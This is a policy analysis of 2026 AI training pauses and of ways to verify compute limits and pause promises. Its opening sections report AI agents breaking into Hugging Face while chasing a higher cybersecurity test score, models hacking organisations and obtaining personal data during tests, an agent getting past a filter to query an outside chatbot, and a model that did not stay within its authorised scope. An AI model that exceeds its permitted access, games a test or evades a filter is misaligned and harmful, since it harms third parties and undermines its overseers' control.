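Most of the year's pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at Meta and Google.

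| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Existing products; GPT-6 Astra began its release on 3 September | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Other training; Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September | Anthropic's staff, perhaps invited reviewers |
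| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | GPT-6 Astra | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales, research and new releases | Anthropic's staff |
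| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | Safety, alignment and security research | Anthropic's staff |

OpenAI described its August pause in detail in *Path to Astra* (2026). The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but the reported statement did not include a figure.

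The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This held back a finished product, not a training run. Customers could see that the model was missing, but not how much OpenAI had lost by shelving it. By late October, Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so shelving GPT-6.1 may not have delayed its successor much.

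OpenAI had its own reasons to stop in both months. A company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and official investigations, and would want to fix the fault even if it had no rivals and had made no promises. These pauses are therefore good evidence that a company will stop when its own training goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that it would stop to reduce a danger that falls mainly on others.

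They were also hardly promises. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause when it was already under way or over, so there was little left to promise. Anthropic's two November measures, by contrast, commit it to future actions. It has undertaken not to begin pretraining before January and to wait 14 days with each new frontier model.

### The delay as Anthropic described it to investors

On 26 October, Anthropic told investors in the risk section of the prospectus for its first sale of shares that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its defences against the theft of weights and intellectual property. It warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic had postponed the start of training and had not stopped any run in progress, despite the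 article's headline. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the public about the delay five weeks after the prospectus appeared.

The prospectus also described the accidents behind the August pause. Four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connected. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained an individual's personal data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

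On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei (2026) presented the same delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a voluntary step towards a slower industry. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if Amodei was not satisfied with progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. The prospectus had given theft as the reason, and the essay added the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions.

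The two accounts are compatible, since "more than a month" in October could easily have become "at least six weeks" in November. Anthropic disclosed the delay before the original start date, so it was not making an excuse after a late start, though it could still have been making an excuse for a late start it already expected.

This is the baseline problem that OPEC+ had with "managed decline". Suppose a company planned to start training on 15 November, but its new data centre will not be ready until 20 December. If it announces a delay until 1 January for safety reasons, it appears to have given up 47 days but has given up only 12. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was in this position, but outsiders could not have ruled it out.

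### How would anyone know?

Tech Trenches objected in a second article that "nobody outside the company saw the original November date." Outsiders also will not see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. The article still concludes that the company probably did change its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

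Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But investors sue over losses, and a company that secretly began training early would probably have a better model sooner, which would help its share price until somebody found out. The wording quoted from the prospectus also commits Anthropic to very little. Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". If that was true in October, starting work in December would not have made it false.

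Employees are a second possible check. Anthropic has about 5,300 of them, according to Mowshowitz, and a large training run needs many engineers. Stigler's arithmetic for secret discounts also applies to leaks by employees. If 50 people know that a run has started early, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With 200 people, it is 87%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives employees an incentive to report by paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases, but an early start would matter to the SEC only if it meant that the company had misled investors.

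These figures are probably too optimistic because they are based on each employee deciding independently. Colleagues tend to share loyalties and may own shares that a scandal would damage. Staff do speak out about the pace of AI in general. Axios reports that several OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that one of them, Leo Gao, said companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. But calling for a general slowdown is much easier than exposing one's own employer. An employee would also have to know the promised date and realise that the company had broken its promise.

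### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), proposed three steps towards "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development without stopping it. Companies would give independent experts, called embedded evaluators, access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

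Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In principle, such an evaluator could solve much of the problem, because someone who can read internal plans, question engineers and see what the company's chips are doing can tell whether a training run has started.

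The best evidence of how such access works comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought that about 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. An outsider could hardly have made this estimate from published results.

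However, readers could not fully check METR's report because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The visit also ended before November, when pretraining was originally due to begin. METR may have seen the plan, but it could not have watched the company keep to the delay, as an evaluator who stayed until January could.

Another weakness of access by invitation is that the host can suspend it, as the Soviet Union did with the American seismologists during its 1987 tests. A company could reduce this problem by giving an evaluator its training schedule in advance and allowing the evaluator to publish, without redaction, whether the company kept to it. This would reveal one date and no technical secrets, and it would fix the baseline before the company had any reason to exaggerate it.

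### The 14-day wait

The second of Anthropic's November promises is to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The promise concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the wait experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit.

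The two-week wait probably slows Anthropic's research little, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, the company loses 1.4 days of progress each time. The loss grows with the improvement between models, reaching 14 days if the new one would double the speed of research. The promise would then restrict Anthropic most in the case it is meant for. The temptation to break it would also be strongest then, just as cartel members have most reason to cheat during a boom.

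The exemption for safety work makes a breach harder to define. A researcher might use the new model to build a better detector of dishonest answers, which is safety work, and then train the next model on the results, which also makes that model more useful. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases but does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

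Such a record should not be hard to produce. A company's computers can normally log which jobs use which model, and a team that ignored the wait would leave hundreds of entries. An embedded evaluator could therefore verify this promise more easily than whether a start date was really cancelled, though outsiders could see neither.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Other developers kept releasing models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had released Grok 4.6 in August. Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's first essay, but xAI does not appear to have announced a training pause. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

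Google also took until September to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU. An early training run could be even easier to hide, because it has no victim who might notice it.

Chinese developers had made no comparable promise and were competing hard on price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sold its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

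Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead and less than a quarter of a six-month one. But Amodei's comparison was with American rivals. In a passage that Lotz quotes, he wrote that a "six-week delay is very substantial" when those companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is two months behind, a six-week delay uses up more than two-thirds of Anthropic's lead, and most of the delay that its February policy could require.

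Anthropic also kept releasing new models. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. The company had already trained them, so releasing them did not break any promise. But customers and rivals saw it release a steady flow of products while it was asking everyone to slow down.

### OpenAI's statement and the White House Accord

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should exceed people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI also promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as one way to set those thresholds.

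The two men complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Shared standards would keep careful developers from losing out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Kaplan described the same problem in February. The two men propose an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law.

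Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Others could hardly prove that OpenAI had broken this promise. The essay sets no date by which OpenAI must give anything up, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

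Amodei's second essay is more specific about enforcement. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Public authorities could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. How to bind developers that refuse such rules is a separate problem.

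The US government has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an accord with Musk, OpenAI's president, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and form a board committee to review the results. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

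On 3 December, officials and companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to announce a process for making sure its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

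Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these milestones are easier to verify than a delayed training run. But none of them limits output, so a company could meet every date while training as many models as fast as it likes. The auditors could be useful for a later promise to limit output if their instructions covered training schedules as well as safety controls.

### Whether competition law allows a joint slowdown

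A joint pause raises an antitrust question that a unilateral one mostly avoids. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally don't weigh the benefits of a plain agreement to limit output before condemning it. Safety is not a dependable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a society of engineers argue that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and it refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous.

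A court might not treat delayed training like a cut in oil sales, because the companies could go on selling their existing models without limit. Courts are also more tolerant of safety standards that leave each firm free to compete, so a rule against large training runs without a written safety case would be easier to defend than a rule that nobody starts before March. But the safety-case rule limits conduct and may not slow anybody down, and an agreement more certain to reduce output would be closer to what the law prohibits.

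In September, Altman said companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before giving the public more assurance about safety, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His examples were independent auditors and safety cases, which are arguments that OpenAI now writes before major reinforcement learning runs. He is probably right about those, but he was not describing an agreement to delay training until a certain date.

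Companies can also act one after another without agreeing on anything. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme in which a developer stops certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. When other developers learn of the failure, they pause related work until they have adequate precautions. In the scheme's first version, pauses are voluntary and enforced only by public pressure. Separate decisions like these carry less legal risk than a contract, but a company that publicly offers to stop if its competitors do may come close to inviting collusion, which is roughly what the Federal Trade Commission accused the oil executive Scott Sheffield of doing.

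Government approval would make an agreement to pause legally safer. Rivals may lawfully lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, and Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave companies an antitrust defence when they carried out voluntary agreements that the government had approved. Until Congress does something similar for AI, the legal uncertainty will discourage cautious companies from coordinating, and companies that don't want to slow down can use it as an excuse.

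### Self-interest and sacrifice

Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to sell itself. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic repeatedly issued warnings close to product launches or fundraising in 2026, and that the delay was described first as a risk to investors and then, once the shares were trading, as an example to the industry. Tech Trenches acknowledges that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic released models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost anything it published would have been close to one or the other.

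The charge about regulation has more substance. A rich company could manage evaluators, government tests and a wait of 60 to 90 days, but they would be a heavy burden on a smaller one trying to catch up. Anthropic had also been promoting a draft bill in Congress, leaked in October, that was much milder than Amodei's essay. It would have let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further. An Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws.

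Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has a different criticism of Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by racing to build superintelligence, the company pushes others to race as well. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company.

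Some evidence suggests that delaying a model can be expensive. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a new model would raise quarterly revenue by 20%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.6 billion. METR's estimate also supports the view that delays matter. If progress has doubled in speed, six weeks now brings about as much progress as 12 weeks did last year.

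The true cost could be much lower. Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers or improve existing models, and engineers may recover some of the lost time by preparing the run more carefully. Anthropic also benefits directly from better protection against theft, since its weights are among its most valuable property, and a company might accept a six-week delay for that reason alone.

Anthropic's share price does not show whether investors expected the delay to cost the company money. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but investors had known about the delay since October. The index company MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy them.

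Anthropic's clearest sacrifice may have come earlier in the year. By Amodei's account, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. Outsiders could see part of this delay, because the company announced Mythos in April but offered it only to about 40 organisations. They cannot observe the delay to the training run. If Anthropic releases its next model in the summer of 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it would otherwise have been ready in the spring.

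## Training compute: what outsiders can and cannot measure

Outsiders could more easily check a promise to limit AI training if it named a quantity they could measure. Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each usually one addition or multiplication. The largest training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But a run a hundred times smaller can fit in a room, and developers can achieve more with a run of that size every year.

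### Two ways to estimate training compute

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the compute for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to improve it. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

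Outsiders often don't know either number, so they have to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) needs about 32,000 chips.

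The electricity demand follows from the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the demand of 10,000 H100s at 10 megawatts (MW), which gives about 32 MW for this run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 320 chips, or 40 servers of eight chips each, and 0.32 MW. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare specify a limit, and the last column below lists those limits.

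| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Power | Limits in the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Two ban larger runs |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | None |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | One bans larger runs, two require a licence |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.32 MW | One bans larger runs |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs so far probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The two strictest limits would therefore forbid runs as large as some that companies have already carried out.

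An estimate from hardware is too rough to show whether a company has slightly exceeded a compute limit. If a company runs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, they perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilisation and 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Without knowing the utilisation, an outsider who had counted every chip still could not tell whether the company had exceeded a limit of 10²⁶. OPEC+ has the same difficulty with a country whose estimated output is 1% over its quota.

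Checking a compute limit involves three questions: whether a company has reported a declared run correctly, whether a known data centre is training a model or serving users, and whether anyone has a data centre that others don't know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and point out that inspectors need all three answers. Accurate reports of other runs are little use if a company or government has left out its largest one.

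### Checking the report of a declared run

Suppose a company reports that it trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the agreed limit. It could log the code, data and chips, and save a copy of the model at regular intervals. An auditor could choose a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations from one saved copy to the next, and check whether the results agree. An auditor who repeats 1% of the intervals has a 63% chance of picking at least one false interval if there are 100, and a 95% chance if there are 300, by the same arithmetic that Stigler used for secret discounts.

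The auditor would need the company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The audit would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as very hard to arrange between rival states. Repeating an honest company's training may also give a slightly different result, because chips don't always round numbers in the same order. If the auditor accepts only tiny differences, some honest companies will fail the test, but accepting larger differences lets more false records pass.

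Chips could also log what they run and sign each record with a secret key stored inside the chip, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed. Some of the necessary security features are already common because they protect customers' data. But the method works only if the key stays secret, and a government may not trust chips that a rival's companies designed. Baker and colleagues think owners might have to replace insecure chips already in use.

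Another design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the processor if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

A company that wants others to believe its voluntary promise could let an embedded evaluator read its logs, which would require no new hardware. The public would still have to trust the evaluator. But when Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

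### Training a model or serving users?

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a model. But its operator could show that its other work leaves too little computing time for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting.

A site with 40,000 H100s has 86 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million, so the operator can rule one out by proving that other work used about 20% of the available time. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 0.7 million chip-hours, so to rule that out the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the time. A lower limit therefore requires much more accurate records, even at a known site.

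Inspectors could check what the operator reports against measurements. Power meters would show how hard the chips were working, and devices on the network cables could record the data passing between chips. Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone would probably not distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to mislead the inspectors. They expect better results if inspectors can also look at the code for a while, because the inspectors can then learn which power readings each kind of work produces.

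Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. When many chips train one model, they must repeatedly exchange proposed changes to its parameters. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 trillion bytes. An answer to a user is only a few thousand bytes of text, so a slow connection can carry the answers but not the changes.

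In one proposed setup, 128 chips have fast connections with each other and very slow ones to everything else. This would need only small modifications to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would need physical access to make sure nobody changed the cables. One such group of H100s could still perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, so the method is better suited to a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ than to one of 10²⁴.

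Companies could start with a simpler system of audited reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI development, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every promise to slow down depends on such reports, including a promise to wait before using a new model in research. If auditors watch only some of a company's chips, the company can use the others to break its promise.

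*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could log every job with its chip-hours and purpose, and have an auditor check the log before publishing the totals. In the paper's example, a company that is slowing down cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen believe that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. Nobody appears to have tested that figure under such conditions. An error of 6% hardly matters when the company has promised a fall from 66% to 20%. But if a company has the equivalent of 1 million H100s, 6% is 60,000, almost twice as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. Such reports could confirm a broad slowdown without ruling out one very large run.

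### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite imagery is the most obvious way to look for an undeclared data centre, and it doesn't require the owner's permission. Almost all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so a large site needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would stand out.

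A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips has no distinctive features on the outside. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite pictures but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to estimate reliably how often small sites go undetected, but cooling equipment similar to that of other buildings could plausibly explain the misses.

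Monitoring small sites also produces more false alarms, because there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A method that wrongly flags 1% of honest sites would produce about 3 to 13 false alarms at the 10 MW threshold and 100 to 300 at the 0.1 MW threshold. Checking electricity records for small sites would also produce many false alarms, because 0.1 MW is an ordinary load for a mid-sized business and there are millions of such businesses.

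Governments could track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and because very few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and confirm it reached a monitored site. The tuna commission made the same choice when it began tracking fish instead of vessels.

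Tracking new chips does not locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres covers the sites of only 15% of the chips, although Epoch AI was not trying to find them all. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could identify the owners of many more chips, leaving about 1 million unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, if anyone could bring them together.

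Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, verification first fails at finding hidden capacity. However low the limit, inspectors can monitor every chip at a known site. They can also still track new chips from the factory, though preventing every small theft becomes harder. But when a violation requires fewer chips, more buildings could hold them and fewer people know about the site. Once inspectors can no longer find hidden capacity, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

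They estimate that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents (hardware with the same performance as 10,000 H100s) are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 32,000 chips in the example fall within that range, so even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might go undetected. They admit that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. Whistleblowers could also reveal a site that looks like any other building.

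If an outsider does not allow inspectors, other countries have to rely on satellites, intelligence and manufacturers' records of where chips went. These might show how much hardware the outsider has, but not how it uses it.

### Which methods are ready

In the table, "access" means permission to enter a site or examine its equipment. The assessments of readiness come mainly from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart.

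| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Could start at once, with access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All three questions | Could start soon; results depend on staff loyalty |
| Chip records | Where new chips go | Feasible with manufacturers' help; older chips are a gap |
| Satellites and power records | Undeclared sites | Work best above about 10 MW |
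| Limits on connections | Joint training by many chips | Small changes to existing technology, with access |
| Repeating samples of logged work | Declared runs | Needs a trusted data centre and more research |
| Network devices and sensors | Use of known sites | Need more design, manufacture and testing |
| On-chip reporting | Declared runs and known sites | Some features exist; not yet secure enough |

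Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. After 18 interviews with experts, they describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement: security features in the chips, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each had an even chance of missing a violation, and the misses were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But a government that silenced its staff would weaken both whistleblowing and staff interviews, so the chance of missing a violation could be much higher. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips over several months, and it had not gone through formal peer review.

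Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods still needed years of research. But they thought countries could verify many agreements almost immediately if inspectors had enough access, because inspectors on site can often do the work of devices that don't exist yet, though this is little help with an outsider that refuses access.

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published another overview, by Ben Harack and colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it combines inspections, cameras, monitoring devices and proofs of training at known sites with satellites, power records and whistleblowers for hidden ones. Like the reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, it focuses on how to verify a limit and does not set one. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitored chips than on hidden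 ones.

The technology for verifying AI workloads was still unfinished in late 2026. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a small group of engineers was working on it. In December, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) said that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. The new tools would let the centres reopen for permitted work. David is not an expert and invites corrections, but Scher and Thiergart's emphasis on physical inspection is consistent with this view.

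Even with better tools, a government would need to know what its own companies were doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A state that can't monitor its own AI industry can't prove to the other that it is holding back. The paper recommends national registers of computing hardware and audits of the sites that house it.

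The same model suggests that verification deters less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. This is the problem of a known last period, discussed earlier. Fear of catastrophe would deter some cheating even without inspections, but it would not deter a state whose main aim was to reach AGI first.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP allows more capable models every year, because developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. If efficiency triples each year, a 10²⁶ run a year from now will achieve what would take 3 × 10²⁶ today. The table shows how this builds up. "Value of the cap" is the compute needed at today's efficiency to match that year's 10²⁶ run, and "chips" is the number of H100s that could match today's 10²⁶ run in 90 days.

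| Years from now | Value of the cap at 3× a year | Chips at 3× | Value of the cap at 6× a year | Chips at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10,700 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 890 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1,200 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 150 |

The number of chips drops below 10,000, where detection becomes much harder, after about 13 months at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one. Governments could keep the limit equally strict by lowering it each year. After three years it would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slower rate or 5 × 10²³ FLOP at the faster one, and governments would have to look for sites that satellites probably can't identify. A fixed limit would be easier to check, but it would become less strict over time.

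The true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated a gain of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check, based on later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there were few suitable models to compare.

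Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. Its own estimate for the same period is about 3,360-fold, or roughly 2.3 times a year. Most of that came from a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A cap could therefore lose much of its strength after one discovery instead of gradually.

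For small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same paper estimates a gain of perhaps only 20-fold over the decade. If small runs benefit less, someone with a few hundred hidden chips would catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is 100 million times smaller than one of 10²⁴, so this is weak evidence about the sizes that matter here.

A fixed cap on training compute would still slow progress considerably. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the effective size of those runs grows by a factor of about 15 each year. A cap would leave only the threefold gain, and might reduce that too if researchers need ever larger runs to discover or benefit from better methods.

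AI could also make efficiency improve faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident the recent speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in compute, so outsiders who watched only the company's chips would have missed it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of basic improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. He is forecasting something his own company is trying to bring about, but if he is right, even a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency could be too low an estimate.

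### Reinforcement learning and work after training

The formula with parameters and tokens describes pretraining, and the compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. Suppose the model with 1 trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens while attempting tasks, and the developer then trains it on the best tenth of them. Generating the attempts takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training on the best ones takes another 6 × 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning therefore adds 6% to the pretraining total of 10²⁶ FLOP under a rule that counts only the training, and 26% under a rule that also counts the attempts.

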